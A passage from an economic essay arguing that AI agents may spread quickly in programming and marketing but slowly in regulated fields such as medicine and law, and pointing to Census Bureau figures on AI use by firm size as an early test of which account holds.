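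This reply is convincing for software and office systems, where the obstacle is mostly labour, but weaker where the obstacle is permission. An agent can prepare an application to a medical regulator overnight, but the regulator still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and patients still take months to recover or fall ill. An agent also cannot make a manager trust it with the accounts. AI might therefore spread through programming and marketing within a few years and through medicine or law over decades, so its speed in one group of fields would be a poor guide to its speed in the other.

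The Census Bureau's figures by firm size could give an early sign of which account is right. Large companies have technical staff who can build AI into their operations, and most small ones don't. In October 2026, 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees used AI, against 40.7% of the largest. If agents take over the work of adopting AI, small firms have the most to gain, and that gap should begin to close.
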